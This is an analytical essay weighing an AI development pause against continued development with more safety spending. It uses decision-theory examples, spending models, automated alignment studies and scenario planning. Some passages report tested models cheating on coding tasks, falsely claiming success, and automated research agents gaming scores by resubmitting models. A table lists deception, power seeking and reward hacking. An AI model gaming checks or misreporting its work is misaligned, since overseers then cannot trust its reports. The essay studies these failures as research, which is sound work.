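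Claude Henry reached a similar result the same year in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*. He showed that planners who replace an uncertain future with its average will choose the irreversible course too often. Both results hold even for someone who is indifferent to risk and cares only about the average outcome.

Suppose, for example, that a government has to decide whether to allow a new kind of AI model. If the model is safe, it brings a gain of 100 units. If it is dangerous, it brings a loss *L* of 500 units. The probability of danger, *p*, is 0.1. Allowing the model at once is worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 500 = 40 units on average.

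The government could wait instead. Waiting costs *c* = 10 and reveals the truth with probability *q*. If the news is bad, the government cancels the model and avoids the loss. If the news is good, it goes ahead. If there is no news, it also goes ahead, because going ahead is still worth 40 on average. Waiting therefore changes the outcome only when the model is dangerous and the government finds out. The probability of that is *q* × *p*, and it saves *L*, so waiting is better when

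*q* × *p* × *L* > *c*.

In this case *p* × *L* is 50 and *c* is 10, so *q* must be more than 0.2.

| Chance that waiting reveals the truth | Average value of waiting | Average value of proceeding at once |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 40 |
| 0.1 | 35 | 40 |
| 0.2 | 40 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 55 | 40 |
| 1 | 80 | 40 |

Uncertainty favours a pause only if the government would learn enough during it to justify the delay. If the government would know no more in a year than it does today, it would lose 10 by waiting and gain nothing.

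The probability of danger matters as much as the chance of learning. With the same gain, loss and cost, waiting can't be worthwhile if *p* is below 2 percent, however much the government would learn. If *p* is above about 17 percent, proceeding at once is worse on average than never building the model. The formula then no longer applies, because a government that learned nothing would not go ahead, and the case for stopping doesn't depend on option value.

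Published estimates of the risk fall on both sides of that line, although the line is based on invented gains and losses. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38 percent of researchers who had published at top AI conferences saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, once AI can outperform people at every task. They also quote Yoshua Bengio's estimate of a 20 percent chance of catastrophe. Irving's estimate is 50 percent. In The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026), the philosopher Carissa Véliz objects that forecasts that vary this widely are poor evidence about the world. She has a point, since nobody can check these numbers against a record of past superintelligences, but her objection applies equally to confident claims that the risk is under 2 percent.

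Irving's essay is a little hard to reconcile with the arithmetic, because a pause might teach very little if the basic disputes will stay open until it is too late. But he estimates a 50 percent chance of danger, which makes proceeding worth 50 − 250 = −200, so he can prefer a pause even if it teaches nothing. He may also mean only that the disputes will stay open while companies race ahead, and that researchers could settle some of them if they had time. Someone who puts the risk at 10 percent needs this second reading to justify a pause, and should be able to say what researchers would learn during it that they couldn't learn otherwise. Researchers may be able to learn some of what they need to know only by building the models.

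After the work of Arrow, Fisher and Henry, Larry Epstein showed in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* (1980) that the prospect of learning can favour either more caution or less, depending on the details of the problem. Alistair Ulph and David Ulph considered greenhouse gases in *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning* (1997). A government that expects to learn soon how harmful emissions are might reasonably emit more this year, because it can cut sharply later if they prove very harmful. If it didn't expect to learn more, it might have to cut now as a precaution.

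That reasoning works only if the government can still cut back later. Someone who trusts governments to notice danger and stop AI development in time can let it continue for now, so Peter Barnett's claim that governments may lose the power to stop it matters a great deal.

Precautions can be irreversible too. Charles Kolstad's *Learning and Stock Effects in Environmental Regulation* (1996) compared the permanence of emissions with that of spending on emission controls, which can't be recovered if the controls turn out to be unnecessary. He found that the irreversibility of the spending could matter more. A halt to AI development might also do lasting damage, for instance if it never ended.

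### Lives and growth

Delay does harm even when it ends on time. If advanced AI would cure diseases, some people it would have saved will die during a pause.

About 60 million people die each year, out of roughly 8 billion alive. Suppose, very generously, that advanced AI would prevent all of these deaths and that a pause delays it by one year. Counting only people alive today, the pause would save more lives than it loses, on average, if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than about 0.75 percentage points. If AI would prevent one death in ten, the threshold falls to about 0.075 points. Both thresholds are small compared with a 10 percent risk of extinction. But a pause that did not change how developers build AI would lower the risk by less than either threshold, so it would lose more lives than it saved.

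The economic cost of a pause could also be very large. *AI risks are not fundamentally unique*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites simple growth models in which AI that can replace human labour raises economic growth at least tenfold. Nearly all growth would then come from AI, and stopping AI would be much like stopping technology in general. The post compares a pause today to a pause on electricity in 1880.

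If growth did rise from 3 percent a year to 30, each year of delay would leave the economy about a fifth smaller than it would otherwise be, for as long as the fast growth lasted. In the worked example, a cost of waiting above 50 would rule out a pause however much people learned from it. But AI able to replace nearly all human labour could also escape human control, so anyone who uses these growth models to show that delay is expensive has to accept much of what worries those who favour a pause.

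Hindsight also makes the electricity comparison more persuasive. People today know that electricity didn't end the world, and nobody in 1880 had a serious reason to think it would. The comparison is more useful as a point about timing, because halting a technology does more harm once an economy depends on it. Peter Barnett lists dependence on AI among the developments that would make restraint harder. If both points are right, a halt would be easier and less harmful now than later, although stopping too early can mean stopping before the models are strong enough to teach researchers much.

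Supporters of a halt also think it would mean giving up less than critics suppose. Ralston agrees that advanced AI can save lives, but argues that specialised systems such as self-driving cars and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, could do much of this. He adds that the world has barely begun to use the models it already has. This seems right for the first years of a pause, when companies and hospitals would still be adopting existing models, but it is less convincing for a pause of decades. Scher and colleagues, who have decades in mind, concede that their proposed agreement would mean giving up beneficial AI and the American lead, and would cost industry and financial markets money.

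### Precaution on both sides

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that precaution against one risk often creates another. A rule against taking any step that might be disastrous can therefore forbid every option, including doing nothing.

*Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, by the pseudonymous writer wolajacy (2026), uses precaution to argue against a pause. It describes a future in which people never build superintelligence as worse than a moderate risk of extinction. It reverses the title of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, arguing that everyone dies if nobody builds it.

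A halt could also bring political dangers, because governments would have to monitor chips and research for years and could misuse those powers. Scher and colleagues admit that their proposed agreement creates some pathways to authoritarian rule, but judge that risk smaller than the existing risk from AI used for surveillance and repression. Their judgement is about politics over several decades, and it deserves at least as much doubt as a forecast of AI capability.

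An appeal to caution doesn't settle the matter, but the two sides fear different kinds of loss. If people die during a pause, the survivors can still build the technology later, whereas extinction leaves nobody to try again. This gives extinction special weight as long as the pause ends. If it never ends, both losses are permanent, and the choice requires comparing the two futures directly.

### Whether a pause would end

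Nobody has convincingly explained how to tell when it would be safe to resume development. Scher and colleagues want the halt to last until the critical problems of alignment are solved. Under the October 2025 statement, development could resume only with broad scientific consensus and strong public buy-in. Reasonable people could disagree for decades about whether either proposal's conditions had been met.

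Peter Barnett observes that benchmarks often miss important abilities and that their scores are hard to translate into levels of risk. He offers this as a reason to act early, but the same problem would also make it hard to tell when a pause could safely end.

In the worked example, a halt that no evidence could end has a *q* of zero. It is a permanent ban, so its supporters would have to argue that building the model is worse than never having it. Those who want only a pause could avoid this by naming in advance the findings that would end it. For example, they might ask for an interpretability method that exposes hidden aims which other researchers have deliberately trained into a model. A developer could pass or fail such a test, though the test itself might be wrong.

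Matthew Barnett, a different writer from Peter Barnett and much more sceptical of a halt, warned in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023) that a pause could turn into a ban without anyone having argued for one. He sorted past moratoriums into those that governments or scientists soon lifted, such as the 1974 halt to some recombinant DNA experiments, and those that became lasting bans, such as the bans on human cloning, which may never be lifted. He thought an indefinite pause on AI was plausible and would be much worse than a brief one.

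Katja Grace (2026) takes the opposite view in *Live disagreements with people around me*, though she is responding to opinions she keeps meeting and not to his essay in particular. She thinks there is little risk that a halt would last extremely long, because people won't forget about AI if it is as valuable as its supporters say. She compares worrying about this now to being on fire and refusing to let anyone put the fire out, in case you can never get warm again. She also considers the stakes of regulating too much tiny compared with those of regulating too little. She finds the opposing view so odd that she admits she may be missing something.

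She may be missing how a restart would happen. wolajacy argues that AI progress depends on cheaper chips and rapidly growing investment, and that investment depends on momentum. If a pause broke that momentum, investors might not come back, and the pause would probably become an AI winter, a long period with little money or interest, even if people still knew that AI was valuable. But chips would keep getting cheaper, so this is better evidence for a long delay than for a permanent one.

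History doesn't clearly favour either side. Grace used human cloning in 2022 to show that restraint is possible, but the example also supports Matthew Barnett's argument, because societies are still holding cloning back. However, governments expect far more wealth and military power from AI than cloning ever offered, so they would have much stronger reasons to lift a ban on AI.

In the worked example, a pause with a 50 percent chance of revealing the truth made waiting worth 55, against 40 for proceeding. If there is also a chance that the pause never ends, waiting remains the better choice only while that chance is below about 23 percent. Grace's "low" might mean 2 percent or 20, and waiting would be better in either case. But with Irving's 50 percent chance of danger, waiting would be better even if the pause were certain to be permanent, since never building the model is far better than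 proceeding, which is worth −200.

The risk that a pause becomes permanent also depends on how governments or companies design it. A pause that expires unless somebody renews it is less likely to last forever than one that continues until everybody agrees to end it. Irving's *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026) defends a version in which one company stops training, moves its staff to alignment and products, and starts again if its rivals don't follow. With an automatic restart, however, training would resume even if nobody had learned how to make the next model safe.

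## The case for continuing while spending more on safety

A pause gives safety researchers more time, but not more staff, computers or better ideas. People who favour continuing think those matter at least as much. They argue that safety research is worth funding whether AI progress turns out to be fast or slow, that the most useful research requires access to the models it is meant to make safe, and that better models speed up this research because they can do a growing share of it.

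Most people who want a halt accept the first step of the argument. A safeguard that takes eight months to build instead of twelve will be ready sooner, however wrong the forecasts were. The case for continuing therefore depends on the other two steps. If researchers could do their best safety work on the models they already have, they could do it during a pause.

### Research that needs new models

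Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, argued in a 2023 essay that a pause would hold back alignment research. She wrote that nobody gets a complex system exactly right the first time, so engineers have to build it, find the faults, fix them and try again. A pause would interrupt this process by confining researchers to models no stronger than GPT-4, which she thought developers could already align pretty well. She expected alignment research to enter a "winter", in which plausible but false ideas would become orthodoxy because nobody could test them.

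Her evidence was the period before GPT-3 appeared in 2020. Researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to study, so they wrote theory and ran toy experiments, which she judged did very little good. The comparison is a bit unfair to a pause, because researchers would have had GPT-4 to study during a pause in 2023, whereas in 2019 they had no capable language model.

Nobody paused, so her prediction remains untested. But some later findings would have been hard to make with GPT-4, which could complete only tasks that take people a few minutes. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, cites tests in which models were given impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45 percent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success 29 percent of the time. Researchers could hardly have learned from GPT-4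 how a swarm of agents behaves when it attacks another company's computers.

On the other hand, a lot of safety research in 2026 still uses small models. Belrose also stressed that researchers can read and change every value inside a neural network, which nobody can do with a brain, but they can already do this with existing models. She was probably right about some kinds of research but too pessimistic about the field as a whole.

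Her argument is also weaker against a pause today, because researchers would have the models of late 2026 to study and are far from having learned all they could from them. It now rests on the claim that the next models will fail in ways that present ones don't. Irving expects a "phase shift" beyond human intelligence, which would strengthen that claim, since researchers could learn what had changed only by studying the new models. He still wants a pause, because nobody might be able to control those models.

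### What to pay for first

Anyone spending money on safety also has to decide what to fund first. Toby Ord, a philosopher then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, considered this question in a mid-2010s essay on the timing of work to reduce existential risk.

Ord argued that the further away a danger is, the harder it is to tell what would help, so someone who spends a decade on one approach may find that it addressed the wrong problem. This favours waiting. But some work is more useful the earlier it happens, such as correcting a mistaken strategy, learning skills or recruiting people who go on to recruit others. Ord thought an early hour of recruiting could well produce a hundred hours of work later. Research that has to proceed in stages also needs an early start, although he was least certain about this consideration.

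When Ord wrote, the median expert in a survey he cited gave human-level AI an even chance of arriving by 2040. He recommended building the field of AI safety first and leaving most research on specific dangers until later. He thought such research could easily be worth less than a tenth as much then as it would be later.

If danger could arrive in two years, building the safeguards needed by then has to come before training students, who won't be ready for five years. In a note added to the essay, Ord credits Owen Cotton-Barratt with another reason to prepare for an early arrival. The sooner the danger comes, the fewer people will have worked on it, so each additional person makes more difference.

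Slow safety projects are still worth funding, because the danger may come late. In *Broad Timelines* (2026), Ord gives a median date of 2038 for transformative AI, which he loosely defines as AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that doubles the pace of scientific and technological progress. His 80 percent range runs from three years to 100. He gives transformative AI about a one in five chance of arriving within five years, so a project that takes five years to produce results keeps about four-fifths of its expected value.

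A reader who commented on the forum version of *Broad timelines* expected much faster progress, with a 50 percent chance that AI would fully automate AI research within five years. On that estimate, the same project would keep only half its value. It would still be the better choice if its full value were more than twice that of the best quick project, which is not unusual for founding a research field.

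None of this requires AI development to continue. Ord himself thinks a ban on superintelligence is possible, according to *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, a July 2026 podcast interview.

### How much to spend

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) starts from the roughly $10 million at which American government agencies value a life when they write safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. He offers Covid-19 as a rough precedent, since the United States gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP in lost activity during a pandemic with a mortality rate of about 0.3 percent.

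People's willingness to pay for safety is useless if money can't buy it, so Jones models that too. People divide their income between consumption and safety, and face a single risk of extinction at the end of a period of several years. In slightly simplified notation, if they spend *x* on safety, the risk is

*δ*(*x*) = *δ*₀ × [(1 − *φ*) + *φ* × e^(−*αx*)].

Here *δ*₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything on safety, *φ* is the share of that risk that spending can remove, and *α* is how effective the spending is. The first dollars remove the most risk. People should keep spending until another dollar of safety is worth no more to them than another dollar of consumption.

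In the baseline case, the period is ten years, the initial risk is 1 percent, and spending can remove at most half of that risk. Spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The table shows the best level of spending in this case and how it changes when Jones varies one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Best yearly spending, share of GDP | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% |
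| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| Five years until the danger | 16.9% | 0.78% |
| Twenty years until the danger | 10.2% | 0.62% |

Jones also ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random from ranges he considered reasonable, including initial risks between zero and 2 percent. The optimal level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP, or about $6,900 a year for each American. It was at least 1 percent in about two-thirds of the runs. It was zero in 33.1 percent of them, because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it. These figures leave out the welfare of future generations, and giving it even a modest weight raises the average to 18.4 percent.

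The exact percentages aren't very reliable, because nobody has measured how much a given amount of spending reduces the risk. The more robust result is that even a small risk of killing everyone can justify enormous spending if the spending works. But Jones assumes that AI will be developed, so his model can't be used to decide whether it should be, and someone could accept every number in the table and still support a halt.

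He also assumes that only the total spent matters, so five years of research on a doubled budget would reduce the risk as much as ten years on the original one. That is reasonable for buying sandbags, but research may be harder to speed up with extra money.

### Paying machines to do the research

An AI model can work through the night and costs far less than a person. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), published in April, examined whether models that were already helping to build their successors could also help to align them. A larger study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), followed in August. In that study, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 researched how to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of small, openly available models.

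| Failure | What the model does wrong | Model to be fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | Qwen3.5-2B |
| Jailbreaks | Obeys a harmful request disguised by a trick | Phi-4-mini |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions planted in a document or tool result | Qwen3.5-2B |
| Power seeking | Takes secret or harmful steps to gain an advantage it doesn't need | Llama-3.2-3B |
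| Deception | Under pressure, states things it "knows" are false | Gemma-2-2B |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | Llama-3.2-3B |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | Olmo-3-7B |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information improperly | Phi-4-mini |
| Reward hacking | Satisfies the measure of a task instead of its purpose | Qwen3.5-2B |
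| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | Olmo-3-7B |

Five agents worked on each failure at the same time. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, chose a training method and wrote a short paper describing it. Once a monitoring model had approved the code, the agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate program scored the result. The agents read one another's findings and tried again, for up to 48 hours. The rules forbade training on test questions or copying a stronger model's behaviour.

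Chen and colleagues scored each method by how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score it closed, taking the geometric mean across three to five benchmarks. A method that closed 80 percent of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third scored zero, where an ordinary average would give 53 percent, so an agent couldn't win by fixing only the easy cases. They also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

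Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the leading method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods kept working on models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 human researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, had up to eight hours each to propose a method. They offered 30 ideas for seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, taking an average of 6.4 hours to overtake it. On deception, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap, while the six human proposals closed 20 percent on average. The best human proposal came much closer to the agents' result, with Anthropic putting the agents' lead over it at 20 percent.

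The contest favoured the agents, because the humans couldn't test and revise their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck alone would have raised it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both points and don't treat the contest as a direct comparison. They see the result as support for a division of labour in which people choose the tests, agents search for methods, and people refine what the agents find. An agent costs about $4 an hour and a researcher $150, so this arrangement could be a very good bargain even if the humans would have won a fairer contest.

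The small models have only about 2 to 7 billion parameters, so Chen and colleagues also ran a test with a model closer to the frontier. They had Claude Sonnet 5 fix an early version of Opus 4.8, a somewhat stronger model. Sonnet 5 closed 65 percent of the gap in about 60 hours, compared with 72 percent for the released version of Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training. Both figures come from Petri, a tool that stages conversations to provoke bad behaviour. Petri was an independent check in the main experiment, but here Sonnet 5 was trying to improve the model's Petri score, so the result is weaker evidence that the model would behave well elsewhere.

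Nobody tested whether the improvements survive extensive later training on other tasks. The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model to get a higher score by chance. Chen and colleagues first released the study as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title is fairer because it drops "reliably" and adds "well-characterized".

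### Research that nobody knows how to mark

Well-characterised failures are the ones researchers can already measure. Anthropic concluded from its earlier study that the main difficulty is getting from ideas to good tests of them. Bowkis and colleagues, including Irving, think automated research could go badly wrong at this step, even if the AI systems doing it aren't trying to sabotage it.

The concern is with tasks that have no clear standard of success and that people judge badly. One is deciding what a set of experiments implies about a model that nobody can safely test in the real world. Another is combining many results into one estimate of risk. Suppose five studies each have a 10 percent chance of wrongly finding a model safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five are wrong is one in 100,000. If all five depend on the same doubtful assumption, it could be as high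 as one in ten. Copies of one AI model are likely to share assumptions, and training them to please human reviewers may leave the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to catch.

*Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three cases at the research organisation Arcadia Impact, where each run produced a couple of hundred batches of jargon-filled output. Researchers who read the output often formed wrong impressions, and the agents often raised a score without achieving the task's purpose.

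AI could also help with the checking. *Can we safely automate alignment research* proposes using automated researchers for a huge amount of work on ways to evaluate research, including ways to detect scheming AI systems. That seems the best use for them, though people would still have to judge whether the new checks worked.

A further problem with the third step of the argument is that better models also speed up capability research. They probably do this more easily than they speed up alignment research, because developers can measure a model's programming skill much more directly than its trustworthiness. Chen and colleagues themselves worry that alignment may improve more slowly than capability. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a 2026 position paper, disputes the assumption that alignment research will speed up enough to keep pace with the dangers of more capable AI. Some forecasters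 rely on that assumption when they predict that most alignment work will happen in a critical period of six to 12 months.

### Steps that money can't hurry

Even research that everyone knows how to judge may take a fixed amount of time, however many people work on it. Adding researchers speeds up only the work that can be divided among them.

Suppose that a safety programme would take its present staff five years, and that *s* of those years consist of steps that must follow one another. The rest is work that more people can share. With *n* times the staff, the programme takes

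*s* + (5 − *s*)/*n* years.

| Staff | Three years of sequential work | One year of sequential work |
|---|---|---|
| Present staff | 5 years | 5 years |
| Twice as many | 4 years | 3 years |
| Ten times as many | 3.2 years | 1.4 years |
| Unlimited | 3 years | 1 year |

If danger arrives in two years, ten times the staff would let the second programme finish in time, but no budget would be enough for the first. The first can finish in time only if the danger comes later or its steps take less time. This is the main objection to relying on safety spending alone, and Jones's model does not include it. It also explains why another reader of Ord's essay complained that too much work goes to alignment relative to gaining time.

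Nobody knows which programme AI safety resembles. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thinks its hardest parts are sequential. *How to parallelize inherently serial theory work* quotes his examples, Einstein's general relativity and Grothendieck's simplification of algebraic geometry, which he believes each took one person years of thought. Experiments can also be sequential, if researchers need the result of one to design the next. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) predicts that alignment will take several rounds of experiments, and that AI will help with them but won't be "a magic bullet".

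The best reply is that AI can shorten the steps themselves. If it halved the three years of sequential work in the first programme, tenfold staff would finish in 1.7 years, before a danger two years away. The August study shows how this could happen. Its agents repeated a cycle of proposing, training and testing many times in two days, but only because each test was quick. Chen and colleagues expect some harder failures to appear only when a model works on its own for days, and expect researchers to need many long runs to observe them.

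The same limits apply to the people and machines making AI more capable. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that research depends on how well work can be divided and coordinated, as well as on how much effort is available. If capability research also has steps that can't be hurried, danger may arrive later than the number of AI researchers alone would suggest. The delay would help even if safety research were no faster.

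### When safety research makes AI stronger

Safety research can also hasten the arrival of dangerous AI. Training language models on people's ratings of their answers made the models better behaved and also much more useful. Belrose argues this shows that alignment and capability research are almost inseparable, so a pause on one would damage the other. But if they are inseparable, spending more on safety also speeds up AI development.

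Differential technological development is the idea that society should hold back dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, Nielsen (2024) traces the term to a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Researchers sometimes use the idea to defend their work, arguing that it advances alignment more than capability. Soares rejects this defence in *A note about differential technological development* and thinks most such work does more harm than good.

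He imagines that alignment needs 1,000 person-years of research. Many people can share 900 of them, but the other 100 consist of four projects that each take 25 consecutive years. Suppose that dangerous AI is 26 years away. If a discovery completes hundreds of the shared person-years but brings AI two years closer, the long projects have only 24 years left and alignment fails, even though the discovery did far more for alignment than for capability.

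How much this matters depends on the time to spare. Soares's projects would finish only one year before a 26-year deadline, so losing 4 percent of the time would be enough to ruin them. In the five-year programme with one year of sequential work, ten times the staff would finish in 1.4 years, and the danger arrives in two. The extra staff would defeat their own purpose only if they brought the danger forward by more than seven months. That seems unlikely if safety remains a small part of AI research, but nobody can be sure of having those seven months when the date is unpredictable.

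A reply to *A note about differential technological development* questions whether the total time left matters most, and gives more weight to the period between understanding the basic route to general AI and reaching strong superintelligence. The writer roughly guesses that each doubling of this period could be worth 0.5 to 1 percent of the value of the future. Keeping the AI systems in use close to what is technically possible might lengthen this period, so some work that advances AI now could still leave people better prepared.

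Funders can also choose research that adds little to capability, such as protecting models from theft, over research that might make models more capable, such as better training methods. Automated research is harder to classify. Anthropic has released the software behind the August study so that others can align their own models, but agents that can raise a safety score could probably be set to raise a programming score instead. Another comment on Soares's note warns that researchers can reach almost any conclusion about the net effect of their own work and will want to conclude that it does good, which is a reason to have someone else judge it before funders spend the money.

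## Planning for several futures at once

Halting AI development looks best if danger arrives without warning, and wasteful if progress would have stalled anyway. Continuing with more safety research looks better if danger builds slowly enough for people to study it. The choice would be fairly easy if people knew which future was coming. When they don't, they can use scenario planning, in which they describe several futures and ask how each plan would do in all of them.

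Robust decision-making does the same with a computer, using hundreds or thousands of futures. In *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013) explain how the RAND Corporation, an American policy research institute, uses it under deep uncertainty. They define deep uncertainty as when decision-makers don't know, or can't agree on, how actions lead to results or how likely future events are. The dispute over AI fits both halves of the definition, because people disagree about how likely a catastrophe is and how a pause would change that likelihood.

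Planners usually predict the future and then pick the best plan for it. Lempert and colleagues think that when predictions are poor, people may argue endlessly about them, or agree on one and choose a plan that fails if the prediction is wrong. Robust decision-making starts with the plan instead. Planners list their goals, options and uncertainties, then use a computer model to estimate how each plan would do under many sets of assumptions. They look for what the failures have in common, change the plan, and weigh the drawbacks of the change against the failures it prevents.

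RAND did this for a water agency in Southern California, whose 2005 plan had left out climate change. The researchers ran the plan through 200 cases, and in about 120 of them it cost at least 20 percent more than the agency's best estimate. The plan could cope with any one of three conditions alone, but most of the high-cost cases came from all three occurring together: at least 10 percent less rain, at least 3 percent less of it soaking into the region's aquifers, and more damage than expected to imported supplies.

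The researchers next tested a version in which the agency would compare projected supply with demand every five years and act if the gap passed a set limit. That alone cut the number of expensive cases to about 30. The agency adopted this version, along with more recycling and more storage of water from wet years, which left 25 expensive cases.

The success of this adaptive control is encouraging for people who want the same for AI. But a water agency can check every five years because an aquifer takes years to run low, while a dangerous AI ability might appear with much less warning.

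### Choosing by regret

Planners can also compare policies by regret, which is how much worse a policy turns out than the best policy for the future that arrives. For each policy and future,

regret = loss under this policy − lowest loss under any policy.

The minimax-regret rule picks the policy whose largest regret is smallest. The 2026 climate paper *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* applies this rule to policies tested across 100 differently built models.

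The table below applies it to AI, using invented losses. In the first future, dangerous abilities appear in weak forms before strong ones. In the second, they arrive suddenly, and in the third, AI progress levels off before AI becomes very dangerous. The conditional rule lets development continue until a test result requires a stop. Regrets are in brackets.

| Policy | Gradual danger | Sudden danger | Plateau | Largest regret |
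|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing with safety investment | 20 (10) | 100 (80) | 0 (0) | 80 |
| Halting | 30 (20) | 20 (0) | 40 (40) | 40 |
| Conditional rule | 10 (0) | 80 (60) | 5 (5) | 60 |

Halting has the smallest maximum regret because the other policies do so badly if danger is sudden. It is the worst of the three policies in the other two futures. Without the sudden future, the largest regrets are 10 for continuing, 40 for halting and 5 for the conditional rule, so the conditional rule is best.

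The conditional rule can also win with all three futures included. Suppose faster detection lets developers stop sooner and cuts the rule's loss in the sudden future from 80 to 50. Its regret there falls to 30, which is now its largest regret and is less than halting's 40.

A more cautious rule, max-min, ignores regret and picks the policy with the best worst case. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of models that combine climate and economics, describes the choices this rule produces as often too conservative. In the example, max-min favours halting even after detection improves, because halting loses at most 40 and the conditional rule can still lose 50. Two governments that agree on every number in the table could therefore choose different policies if they use different decision rules.

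### Which futures to include

Neither rule requires probabilities, which is attractive when nobody can agree on them. But both rules give full weight to every future in the table and none to any future left out, so whoever draws up the table has already made a crude judgement about probability. A planner who thinks sudden danger has a one in five chance would be foolish to leave it out, but would also be foolish to let it decide the matter if they thought the chance was one in a million.

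Leaving out good futures also changes the answer. Britain's Government Office for Science prepared scenarios for the AI Safety Summit in November 2023. It started with five uncertainties, each with two extreme outcomes, which gave 32 combinations. It narrowed these to 13 that seemed coherent, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. The office deliberately avoided any largely benign scenario, according to its *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*.

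That may be sensible for finding weaknesses in a policy, but it would be a poor basis for choosing one by regret. Removing the plateau from the example cuts halting's largest regret from 40 to 20, so halting then beats the conditional rule even with faster detection. The Government Office for Science's newer set, in *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), includes a milder future called "Slow Burn", in which AI progress slows and security measures contain most harms.

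Other futures might count against a halt. If a reckless rival took the lead during the halt, the regret from halting could be larger than any in the table. The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI Possible Futures* describes five more scenarios, chosen partly to provoke thought. Such a set can help people notice dangers they had missed, but the number of its scenarios a policy works in would not show how safe the policy is.

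### The range to 2030

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a broad review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, uses four scenarios for AI progress to 2030 developed by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

| AI progress | What AI can do in 2030 | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Stalls | Tasks that take people hours, but unreliably and with a lot of help | The speed of passenger aircraft, which levelled off after 1960 |
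| Slows | Useful work as an assistant, including tasks on a computer or the web | Antibiotic discovery, which slowed after the 1960s |
| Continues | Many professional tasks that take people a month, with only high-level direction | Moore's law, under which chips doubled in power about every two years |
| Accelerates | Cognitive work at or above human level, in pursuit of broad goals | DNA sequencing, which improved faster than exponentially from 2000 to 2020 |

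The report treats all four scenarios as plausible and finds little expert agreement on which is most likely. Governments could underestimate quickly emerging abilities, or overreact to advances that turn out to have little practical use. The report therefore calls contingency planning across several scenarios "essential".

The first scenario, in which progress reaches its limits after 2025, already needs some revision because Epoch's index was still climbing in September 2026. Progress could still stall, but at a higher level.

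The four scenarios differ in how fast AI progresses, but that speed doesn't show whether danger would arrive gradually or without warning. Single abilities can jump while the average rises steadily, so a sudden danger could appear even in the scenario where progress slows. A government that prepared for all four speeds, but assumed in each that it would see danger coming, would have left out sudden danger, the possibility that determines the answer in the example.

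### AI 2027 and its grades

RAND's method uses a great many futures with little detail in each, whereas *AI 2027*, which the nonprofit AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes one future in detail. In it, a fictional company called OpenBrain builds AI that is especially good at AI research. During 2027, its AI advances from fully automating the company's coding to superintelligence.

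In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, says that a vague story is more likely to be true, but a detailed one gives people specific claims to examine, even if that exact story is unlikely. A detailed story also lets its authors check their work later, by seeing whether events are going in roughly the same direction and estimating how fast they are moving compared with the story.

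The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the first check of the scenario, estimated that progress on the measurable predictions was at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, would reach 85 percent by mid-2025, but the actual figure was 74.5 percent. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the forecast of $18 billion. The AI Futures Project had expected the leading American company to be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but later judged the lead to be two months at most.

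In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) raised the estimate in August to between 70 and 90 percent of the scenario's pace. This doesn't show that progress sped up, because they also changed the list of predictions and dropped the benchmark forecasts for mid-2025, when progress had been surprisingly slow. They expect an "automated coder" in mid-2027 at 75 percent of the scenario's pace, and in early 2028 at 60 percent. An automated coder is an AI so useful for programming that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using it.

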